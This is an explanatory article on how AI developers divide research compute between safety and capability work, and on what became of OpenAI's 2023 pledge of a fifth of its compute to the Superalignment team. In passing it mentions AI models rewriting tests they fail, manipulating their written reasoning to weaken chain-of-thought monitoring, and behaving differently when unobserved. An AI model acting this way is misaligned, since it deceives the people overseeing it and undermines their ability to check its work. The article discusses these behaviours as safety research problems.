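# How AI developers divide automated research capacity between safety and capabilities

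## What is automated research capacity, and who divides it?

Automated research capacity is the amount of research an AI developer can get done with AI models. It consists of the models' labor and the computing power that the models and their experiments use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies have a good deal of it, because they build the strongest models and use them to help develop the next ones by writing code, running experiments and analyzing results. These companies also do research aimed at keeping their models from causing harm, so each one divides its automated research capacity between safety and building stronger models, whether by decision or by default.

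Whether faster research makes AI safer may depend on how developers divide automated research capacity between safety and capabilities. Discussing this split requires careful wording, because the same developer can truthfully report safety's share as 4 percent or 20 percent, depending on which total it divides by.

### Three uses for the same chips

"Compute" means computing power from specialized chips, and people measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or money. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's supply at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), give or take half a million.

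Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a developer's compute into three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means running trained models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Capability research trains stronger models and looks for better methods of building them. Research compute is everything apart from serving customers, so it covers experiments, training, and inference (running trained models) for the agents that work inside the company.

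Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for things like experiments at various scales, basic research and synthetic data, which models generate for training other models. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23 and 12 percent of research compute spending. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but they suggest that most research compute pays for trial and error, which a company can hand to AI agents and redirect to a different question at short notice.

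The uses compete because a chip that can do one of these jobs can generally do the others. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic runs its model Claude on a million Amazon chips, most of which serve customers. In the evening, Anthropic uses some of the chips for training runs, which it pauses during the day when customers need the chips again.

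More chips would ease the competition, but they take a long time to arrive. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and typically pays more per unit for what it adds at short notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company describes its capacity as one shared resource for which customer demand exceeds supply. In the prospectus behind Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, it says it expects the availability of compute to remain the principal limit. Over any few months, then, the total is close to fixed, and an hour of chip time used for safety research is unavailable to customers or capability research. Safety research that can run on otherwise idle chips is an exception, because it takes little from other uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for public accounts of compute,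 allows 7 percent in its illustrative example for idle chips, such as spares and new racks not yet in use.

### What a research agent does all day

A research agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through a task. It reads files, runs commands, checks the results and chooses the next step, for hours if needed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model (one of the strongest of its time) into research and engineering, which includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Agents do some of the research and some of the engineering.

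Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent in the morning whether a training-data filter makes a model less likely to deceive its users. The agent reads the existing code and the notes on earlier attempts. It writes a script to train six small models, three with the filter and three without, and requests chips for them. When one run crashes, the agent reads the error log, fixes the script and restarts the run. In the afternoon it asks all six models the same few hundred questions, compares the answers and writes up the result, perhaps with a suggestion for the next day.

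The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety experiment in which Anthropic ran nine agents in parallel. The agents repeatedly proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and posted their findings to a shared forum. They worked a combined 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22 per agent-hour.

Labor of this kind uses compute in two ways. The agent is itself a running model, so every line it reads or writes requires inference on the developer's chips. The experiments it starts, here the training and questioning of six models, need chips of their own. An agent that tidies up code uses little compute beyond what it needs to run, while an agent that launches a large training run can use many times that amount on the training. A developer needs still more compute if it has another model watch the agents, as Anthropic does. Mint's *AI's role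 in building AI surging?* reports that every agent action on the company's most-used internal platform passes through a monitor first.

An agent and its experiments are separate jobs, which makes accounting difficult. Dean and Larsen therefore want each record of an agent's inference to link to the research jobs the agent launched, and each of those jobs to link back to the agent. Without these links, an auditor could see that 1,000 agents were working on safety projects but not whether they had any chips for experiments.

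Automated research capacity includes both model labor, which is the work agents do, and the compute behind that work. Uplift is how much faster research goes with AI help than without it.

### Research for safety, for capability, and for both

Capability research aims to make models stronger, or cheaper to train and run. For example, researchers might compare two mixtures of training data to see which produces a model that is better at math for the same compute. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm, and includes testing whether a new model gives a beginner real help toward a biological weapon. It has several branches, including interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and alignment, which tries to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. If a coding model quietly rewrote a test that its program failed, an alignment team might train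 the next version to report the failure instead. An AI system that did alignment research at roughly the level of a human researcher would be an automated alignment researcher.

Plenty of work counts as both safety and capabilities research, and training on human ratings is the standard example. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A scoring model learns to predict their marks, and the developer then adjusts the main model until its answers score higher. Before this training, the main model tends to continue whatever text it gets. Afterwards it follows instructions, and it can also learn to refuse harmful requests. This is alignment by the definition above, because the model does more of what its developers intend, but it is also a large part of what makes the model worth paying for. To a customer or a competitor, it hardly matters whether the ratings add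 new ability or only make existing ability easier to use. Capability spillover is the field's term for the part of safety research that also makes models more capable.

Whether the ratings count as safety or capability work depends on the developer's definitions. Dean and Larsen count any compute with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety, so under their rule the ratings are capability work. Anthropic counts alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), and a developer with a similar list could count the same training run as safety work.

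Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They think this is tolerable as long as nobody can get large capability gains from compute labeled as something else. That seems right for their purpose of slowing capability research, but their approach works less well for measuring how much safety research is done. Their category of "non-capabilities" research excludes safety work that spills over into capabilities and includes harmless projects that don't improve safety.

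### Four totals, four shares

A safety share is the fraction of some total that goes to safety research, so it is meaningful only when the total is stated. That total could be all compute, research compute, staff or model labor.

A hypothetical developer has 100,000 identical chips. Half serve customers, and the other 50,000 are used for research. Of the research chips, 10,000 run one research agent each, and 40,000 run experiments and training. Safety research has 2,000 of the agents and 2,000 of the experiment chips, for a total of 4,000 chips. The company also employs 1,000 human researchers, 150 of whom work on safety.

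| Total | Size of the total | Safety's part | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 100,000 chips | 4,000 chips | 4% |
| Research compute | 50,000 chips | 4,000 chips | 8% |
| Research staff | 1,000 people | 150 people | 15% |
| Model labor | 10,000 agents | 2,000 agents | 20% |

All four figures are true on the same day. The numbers are made up, but their order is plausible. Safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models, and some of it depends more on human expertise than on chips, as Anthropic says in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Safety's share of headcount is therefore likely to be larger than its share of chips. The share also depends on which total it is measured against. In Anthropic's own figures for a week of July 2026, safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research was about double its share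 of all research compute.

The more of its compute a company sells, the further apart the two compute shares are. OpenAI put about half of its compute spending into research in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so safety's share of its research compute would be about twice safety's share of all its compute. Anthropic put at least 66 percent into training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's calculation, so its factor would be about 1.5 at most. Safety's share of all compute can also change while safety research stays the same. If the invented developer rents another 100,000 chips to serve its customers, safety falls from 4 to 2 percent of all compute, and the other three rows of the table do not change.

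A share of model labor can mislead in the opposite direction. If the developer moves 1,000 agents from capability to safety, each with the chip it runs on, and leaves the experiment chips where they are, safety now has 3,000 agents, or 30 percent of the model labor. But those agents still have only 2,000 experiment chips, two for every three agents, while the 7,000 capability agents have 38,000, more than five each. Unless the new safety work is mostly reading and thinking, much of it will have to wait for experiment chips.

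People who agree on the total can still measure it in different units. Denain and Wu caution that experiments tend to use chips less fully than final training runs do, because of waiting, failed jobs and debugging. A program of many small experiments would then have a larger share when compute is measured in dollars than when it is measured in arithmetic operations. A pledge to devote a share of compute also needs to specify the date at which the total is measured. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for a fifth of the compute it had secured up to that point.

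### Who decides

In practice, a company's leadership divides the capacity, mostly through budgets that set how many chips and hires each team gets for the coming months. Researchers and agents then submit jobs, which scheduling software ranks by priorities that managers have set, and low-priority jobs wait. A safety team with a sizable budget may therefore still get its results late if a big training run has higher priority. Staff who direct agents also divide the capacity, to a small extent, each time they choose what to ask for.

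Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI belong to larger companies, which decide how much compute each lab has to divide. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind had around half of Google's AI compute in 2025, but says the share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Cloud customers, advertising and Google's other products used the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their chips from cloud companies, and may not control how all of them are used. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude on their own platforms, and Anthropic may be unable to switch the chips that serve those customers to research. Based on Epoch AI's figures, those chips made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

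Outsiders mostly don't know how leaders decide the split. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic does not disclose it in its filing, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

People who want those leaders to favor safety often appeal to differential technological development, the idea that society should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A developer that doubled the pace of both its safety and capability research would not meet that standard.

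## Why would the division decide whether faster research makes AI safer?

If a developer doubles the pace of all its research, stronger models arrive sooner, and so do the methods for keeping them safe. The argument that the division matters starts from there:

1. The danger of a new capability level depends on how much safety knowledge exists when that level arrives.
2. A general speed-up multiplies safety research and capability research by the same factor.
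3. So a general speed-up leaves the amount of safety research per capability level unchanged. That amount changes only if safety's share changes, or if AI helps one kind of research more than the other.

A capability level is any marker of progress, such as the first model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. There is no agreed scale of these levels, but the argument depends only on the order of events. People need to know certain things before such a model exists, and a month later may be too late.

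OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reaches a similar conclusion in *An Alien Mind*. He reports real progress on alignment but warns that it may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence. He concludes that developers must focus their increasingly automated research on finding new alignment methods.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose a developer does 100 units of research a month, 6 on safety and 94 on capability, and the next capability level takes 940 units of capability research. The developer reaches that level after 10 months, having done 60 units of safety research.

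Now AI quadruples the developer's research capacity. The developer does 24 units of safety research and 376 units of capability research each month, so it reaches the next level after two and a half months. By then it has again done 60 units of safety research. It knows as much about safety as it would have without the speed-up, but has had a quarter of the time to act on that knowledge.

If the developer also raises safety's share from 6 to 20 percent, it does 235 units of safety research before reaching the capability level, about 3.9 times as much as it would without the increase. It reaches the level after 2.9 months instead of 2.5, a delay of about two weeks. The delay is short because safety's initial share is so small. Moving 14 percent of total capacity to safety more than triples safety's capacity while reducing capability's by 15 percent.

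| Illustrative case | Safety share | Months to next level | Safety research done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 6% | 10 | 60 units |
| Both kinds four times faster | 6% | 2.5 | 60 units |
| Both four times faster, higher share | 20% | 2.9 | 235 units |
| Capability four times faster, safety twice | 6% | 2.5 | 30 units |
| Capability four times faster, safety twice, higher share | 11.3% | 2.7 | 60 units |

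In the last two rows, AI no longer speeds up both kinds of research equally. If it speeds up capability research fourfold and safety research only twofold, a developer that keeps its shares the same does half as much safety research per level. To prevent that drop, it would have to raise safety's share from 6 to about 11.3 percent.

All of these figures assume linear returns, meaning that twice the research produces twice the results. Real returns are probably lower, because teams duplicate each other's work and find the easy ideas first. With square-root returns, four times the research produces twice the results. Safety results per capability level are then proportional to

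(s / (1 − s))^r

where s is safety's share and r is 1 for linear returns or ½ for square-root returns. Total capacity does not appear in the formula, since it multiplies both kinds of research and cancels out. With square-root returns on both sides, going from 6 to 20 percent gives about 2.0 times the safety results per level instead of 3.9.

Adding research capacity at fixed shares leaves safety results per capability level unchanged only if returns diminish equally in safety and capability research. If safety has square-root returns and capability has linear ones, quadrupling capacity halves the safety results per capability level, and the developer has to raise safety's share to about 18 percent to restore them. Gan assumes, more pessimistically, that the pace of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. Growth in compute at a fixed share then directly speeds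 up only capability research.

Nobody has measured these returns for safety research, so the exact shares are very uncertain. A more reliable conclusion is that speeding up research overall does not by itself put safety further ahead, and could plausibly leave it further behind in several ways.

### Does research done earlier protect later models?

Counting the safety research done before each level makes sense only if that research helps protect later models, and some of it stops helping. For example, OpenAI's main bet for checking its models has been to monitor their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything out and partly because they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. A developer that did 60 units of safety research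 for one level may therefore start the next with less than 60 units' worth of usable knowledge. It would need to do more research per level to stay equally safe, so a fixed share looks worse than it does in the table.

Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger that builds up each month while an existing model is in use. Faster research shortens the time spent with each intermediate model, so a general speed-up could reduce total risk somewhat even if safety and capabilities keep the same shares of research. This is a fair point against the argument as stated, but the reduction is limited because people will keep using the strongest model after it arrives, and its danger each month will still depend on what researchers have learned by then.

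Another objection is that researchers cannot study some safety problems until stronger models exist. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing down in 2023 made little sense for this reason. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers also have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

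Both men run research at companies that profit from stronger models, so the claim calls for some caution. If it is true, it supports a low safety share early on and a higher one as soon as the models are worth studying. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, thinks that time has come. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. If he is right, a developer can no longer justify a small safety share by saying that there is nothing yet to study.

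### Does AI speed up both kinds of research alike?

There is good reason to expect automation to speed up safety and capabilities research about equally, because much of the daily work in both is writing code, training models, running tests and reading results. Jan Leike, a co-author of OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, made this point in a post that *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes. He concluded that by the time an AI system can contribute much to alignment, it may already be automating the rest of machine learning, and that a system only slightly different from the one he wanted might speed up AI progress more than alignment.

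If agents improve most at tasks that can be scored, they will help capability research more than safety research, although safety research has some scored tasks too. Training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, according to Pachocki. IFP, a Washington think tank, likewise notes that gains on tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems, may not transfer to messier ones. An agent trying to make training cheaper can see within hours whether it has succeeded, but one trying to make a model behave well when it believes nobody is watching has no such score, and a model that passes every test might still be hiding something.

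Human judgment could widen the gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of tasks that cannot easily stand in for one another. When AI can do a fraction α of the tasks, even unlimited model labor raises output to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers could do alone, where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. With Tadepalli's value for σ, 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and about 62 times when it can do 80 percent.

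Tadepalli does not separate safety from capability, but the formula applies naturally to each. Suppose AI can do 80 percent of the tasks in capability research but only half of those in safety research, because people must still decide what counts as acceptable behavior or judge whether a reassuring result is convincing. Once the safety team nears its ceiling, giving it more agents has little effect. The developer would have to give it more people or make AI capable of more safety tasks, so those would be the things to bargain over, rather than a share of model labor.

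Safety research may also be short of ideas. If nobody knows which experiment would settle whether a model is trustworthy, running a thousand more may not help. Tadepalli rejects the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, pointing out that it would imply that enough first-year computer science students could together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Likewise, running more copies of a model that lacks good ideas about alignment would not make up for the lack. Agents may eventually supply such ideas and ease the shortage, but that depends on how good they are at safety research, not on how many the safety team gets.

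Some safety work takes calendar time no matter how many agents a developer has. A team may need to watch how a model behaves over months of real use, or wait for outsiders to repeat a result. Suppose half of the 60 units in the illustration are of this kind. When the next level arrives after two and a half months, the developer has done all 30 units that AI can speed up but only 7.5 of the other 30. Raising safety's share to 20 percent increases that 7.5 to only about 9, because the next level still arrives within three months.

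Protection outside the company takes even longer. Hospitals, for example, have to install security updates, and health agencies have to prepare for engineered viruses. IFP worries that defenders in some fields will be unable to build or deploy protections in time, and that automated research would leave them less time. A developer can't fix this directly by dividing its compute differently. It could use its models to help the defenders, but many of the delays are institutional, and only slower capability progress gives institutions more time.

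The central claim holds despite these objections, but they change its implications. A larger share of research capacity helps safety research when it is short of chips or agents. If the shortage is of time, the developer has to slow capability research, and moving a tenth of its capacity to safety barely does that.

### When agents are plentiful and chips are not

According to one argument, developers could give safety research a lot of help while barely slowing capability research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labor, compute for experiments, compute for running agents and compute for training as separate inputs, any of which could run short. If capability research ran short of compute for experiments, its agents would have more ideas than they could test, and another thousand agents would mostly wait to run experiments. The developer could assign those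 thousand agents to safety research instead.

How much additional labor speeds up research depends on whether labor can replace experiments. More thinking might let a team choose better experiments and run fewer of them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labor can replace compute. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more labor keeps raising output even when compute is fixed, but if it is below 1, they are complements, and output levels off as labor is added.

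Here is an illustration with equal weight on each input and experiment compute held fixed. It uses the standard formula, in which L is labor, E is experiment compute and σ is now the elasticity between those two:

output = [½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

| Model labor in capability research | Output if complements (σ = 0.5) | Output if substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
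| 4 | 1.60 | 2.25 |
| 75 | 1.97 | 23.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.3 |

A developer that assigns 25 of its 100 units of model labor to safety loses about 0.3 percent of its capability output if labor and compute are complements, but 23 percent if they are substitutes. A developer with competitors would hesitate to accept the larger loss.

The evidence does not settle which case is real. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its baseline model found that compute and labor are substitutes, but a second model, which accounts for the growing size of state-of-the-art AI models, found that they are complements. Size matters if researchers trust an idea only after it works on an AI model of the latest size, because each test then needs more compute as AI models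 grow. The data also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and agents may combine with compute differently.

Even if the inputs are complements, spare agents are less useful to safety research than they appear. Tadepalli treats the compute that runs automated researchers as a fixed stock, which better software can use more efficiently but cannot replace. If the chips running surplus agents could run experiments instead, a developer short of experiments would do better to switch those agents off than to lend them to safety research. The lent agents would also come without chips for experiments, like the 1,000 reassigned agents in the earlier example. They could still read records of what other agents did, look for security flaws in code or check the reasoning in a safety report. Anything more would take experiment compute, the resource whose loss would hurt capability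 research most.

### Building an AI to do the alignment research

OpenAI made automated alignment research its official goal before it had systems that could do much of it. Its *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) laid out a plan to build an AI system aligned well enough to help solve all the other alignment problems. The company believed it could build such a system without fundamentally new ideas. It also believed that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, so human researchers would gradually move from doing the research to reviewing what AI systems had done.

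Under this plan, faster AI research is good for safety because AI systems do the safety research, but someone has to assign them to it. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* objects that product incentives will probably push companies to use powerful research tools to speed up everything. A company could build an excellent automated alignment researcher, exactly as the plan intends, and then use most of its capacity to build the next model. This is more likely if, as Leike worries, the tools become useful for commercial work before they become useful for safety research, or at the same time.

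Four years later, Pachocki describes much the same goal but is less confident that progress will turn out well without deliberate effort. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. This goal also affects which capabilities OpenAI develops. He says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but does not prioritize that, because automated AI research and alignment seem more urgent. But automated AI research is also the main source of the speed-up, so this choice helps safety only to the extent that OpenAI then uses the automated researcher for safety work.

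Some critics reject the plan whatever share of capacity goes to safety. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Curve Bends You* that alignment is among the hardest things for an AI to get right, even one that means well, because it touches nearly everything else. Mistakes grow as each system helps to shape the next. If he is right, doubling the number of agents on alignment doubles the amount of plausible but subtly wrong research, and might make a developer more confident. OpenAI would reply that people can check the work. That is reassuring for code with a clear test, but much less so for an argument that a model smarter than its reviewers is trustworthy. The disagreement is about the quality of automated safety research, and the ratio calculation assumes that each unit of it is worth having.

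### Slowing down to let safety research catch up

Amodei thinks investing in safety is not enough, and he wants developers to also slow capability progress so that work on reducing risk has time to keep up. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but only if developers spend that time on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability, testing and more careful operations among the uses he has in mind.

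How much safety research gains from a slowdown depends heavily on how the developer uses the freed capacity. Suppose that, before any speed-up, the illustrative developer halves capability research from 94 units a month to 47, so the next level takes 20 months however the freed capacity is used. If that capacity serves customers, safety research stays at 6 units a month and reaches 120 units by then, twice the original amount. If it goes to safety, the total is 1,060 units, nearly 18 times the original. Assuming linear returns surely overstates the benefit of that last increase. With square-root returns, the two gains are 1.4 times and 4.2 times.

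Proposals to slow down do not always specify where the capacity should go. IFP suggests that, once automated research passes a danger threshold, policy should encourage companies to move compute and talent either into safety and resilience research or into spreading existing AI more widely. Both would slow the riskiest work, and the second has economic benefits, but the first would produce far more safety research at each level of capability.

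A developer can also delay some of its work while speeding up the rest. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. Even so, the length of a training delay is a poor measure of how much time safety research has gained. If the six weeks help, it will mostly be because of the safety research Anthropic does during them.

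The deeper disagreement is about how much time safety needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, even taking into account companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement.

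Lifland expects safety to take years, and others think it could. Researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog wrote in 2025 that it could easily take many years to definitively solve the problem of knowing whether an attempt to align a model has worked. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the one before. More agents could shorten some of those steps but could not do them all at the same time.

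Suppose the next level should take five years. After the fourfold speed-up, the illustrative developer would have to cut capability research to about 4 percent of its capacity to take that long. A developer could call this a 96 percent safety share, but it would be close to the halt in capability research that Lifland wants and Amodei rejects.

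## What happened to OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its compute?

The best-known attempt to set safety's share in advance is a promise OpenAI made on July 5, 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, announced a research team they would lead together. OpenAI dedicated 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the team's work, over four years. The aim was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people.

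Less than a year later, both men had left and OpenAI had closed the team. People who knew the team's work told a journalist that it never got close to a fifth of the compute. OpenAI has since said it is keeping the promise. Both accounts could be true, because the company never specified what it had promised.

### Why the plan needed so many chips

Sutskever and Leike thought that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so alignment methods that depend on human judgment, such as training on human ratings, would eventually stop working. They proposed to build an automated alignment researcher and then "use vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work.

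That last step would let the team use compute in place of research staff. An ordinary team grows by hiring, which is slow even with a large budget, and the Superalignment team had only about 25 people at the end, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). A team with a working automated researcher can grow by running more copies on more chips. If one chip runs one agent, as for the hypothetical developer earlier, a fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 could run about 20,000 agents, with nothing left over for experiments. The real ratio could be quite different, but in promising compute, OpenAI was in effect making a promise about how large the alignment staff could become.

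The work leading up to an automated researcher also needed compute. The team planned to have AI systems help judge other systems' answers on tasks that people find hard to grade. It would automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of problems inside a model. To test the whole procedure, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods caught the worst of them. Those training runs would use compute on models that had no use outside the test.

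Still, the plan did not need the same amount of compute throughout. The "vast amounts" would be useful only once an automated researcher existed, and in July 2023 nothing close to one did, so it might have been sensible to use most of the compute in the later years. But the announcement contained no schedule, which later made it difficult to tell whether OpenAI was behind.

The promise impressed people who followed the field at the time. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Zvi Mowshowitz, the critic of automated alignment research, was as skeptical of this plan as of its predecessor, but in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* he called the pledge "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower".

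### A fifth of what, for how long, and for whom?

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", which excludes chips that it bought or rented after the announcement. Many people missed this. The Decoder correctly described the pledge as 20 percent of "today's secured computing power", but the South China Morning Post wrote of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future chips. Leike himself shortened the pledge to "20% of compute", without the date.

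"Secured" is also vague. A company that rents its chips, as OpenAI does, can sign contracts for capacity long before anyone has built it. If undelivered capacity counts as secured, the total could have been well above what OpenAI was running in July 2023.

The four years run to July 2027, but the pledge's wording leaves unclear how much compute OpenAI owed in any one of them. One of Kahn's sources said that the company never told the team whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. The confusion is possible because "compute" can refer to a number of chips or to an amount of chip time. A fifth of the chips would be available throughout the four years, whereas a fifth of a stock of chip time, say one year's worth, could be spread over them in any way.

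Suppose OpenAI had secured exactly 100,000 chips. The three readings would then give safety research the following numbers of chips (a chip-year is one chip running for a year):

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent each year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 percent a year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
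| 1 percent for three years, then the rest | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

In the first year, the only one the team came close to completing, it would have received 20 times as many chips under the most generous reading of the pledge as under the least generous.

OpenAI described what the compute was for in two ways. At the top of the announcement, it introduced the new Superalignment team and its leaders, then dedicated the compute to "this effort", which most readers took to mean the team. Further down, it dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many teams to contribute. Read closely, the pledge was for work on that problem, and the Superalignment team was the main group doing it.

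OpenAI also wrote that the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias, disinformation and other risks. The statement did not mention compute, but a reader in 2023 could reasonably conclude that teaching ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests would not count toward the pledged fifth.

### How growth shrank the promise

The pledge was for a fifth of a fixed stock of compute, so it would be a shrinking share of OpenAI's total as that total grew. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the total rose about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1,743,000 at the end of 2025. These estimates rest partly on OpenAI's own figures for the electrical power of its chips, which rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts.

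The percentages in this table are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates. They show what the pledge would have required if it referred to the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2023, not what OpenAI actually spent on safety.

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity (H100-equivalents) | A fifth of the 2023 stock, as a share | A twentieth of the 2023 stock, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% | 5% |
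| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute stock is 20,600 H100-equivalents. If the pledge had meant a fifth of OpenAI's compute as it grew, it would have come to about 349,000 by the end of 2025.

The 1.2 percent is fairly uncertain. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is wide enough to put the figure anywhere from 0.9 to 1.6 percent. OpenAI was also probably running fewer chips in July 2023 than in December, which would lower the figure. Counting chips that OpenAI had contracted for but was not yet running could raise it a good deal. If by July 2023 OpenAI had already contracted for everything it was running at the end of 2024, a fifth would be about 77,000 H100-equivalents, or 4.4 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. The figure would reach 20 percent only if OpenAI had contracted for all 1.7 million H100-equivalents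 two and a half years ahead.

The 2025 figures would be about twice as high as shares of OpenAI's research compute alone. The shares have probably fallen again since then, because according to Epoch AI the company committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

The pledge had value at the start. Divided among 25 people, 20,600 chips would have been more than 800 each, and giving them up in the first year would have been a sacrifice for a company short of chips. But the sacrifice became smaller every month that OpenAI put it off. If safety results depend on the ratio of safety research to capability research, as argued in the previous section, a fixed number of chips loses most of its value when the chips available for capability research multiply.

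### What the team received

Kahn, the AI editor at Fortune, published his account on May 21, 2024, a few days after the team closed. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute. The company revised its compute budgets every quarter, and the team got far less than a fifth. Between revisions, researchers could ask for extra chips, known inside the company as "flex" compute, but higher-ups routinely refused the team's requests.

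According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, were involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

Five of the sources said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted to fire him, lost his seat on the board and never returned to work at the company. The sources said the team had lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its chips. Another source disagreed, saying the shortage had been there from the beginning. A shortage that began in November might have been fallout from a power struggle, while an earlier one suggests that OpenAI never budgeted for the pledge.

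Leike went public on May 17, the day after his last day at work. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do (CNN, 2024). *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log of the departures, also records that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

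Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their equity. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the shares of former employees who criticized it. The sources may also have been biased, since they came from the team that wanted more chips or were familiar with it, and researchers who compete for scarce chips seldom think they have enough. But Leike made much the same complaint under his own name, and all of the sources agreed that the team never received close to 20 percent.

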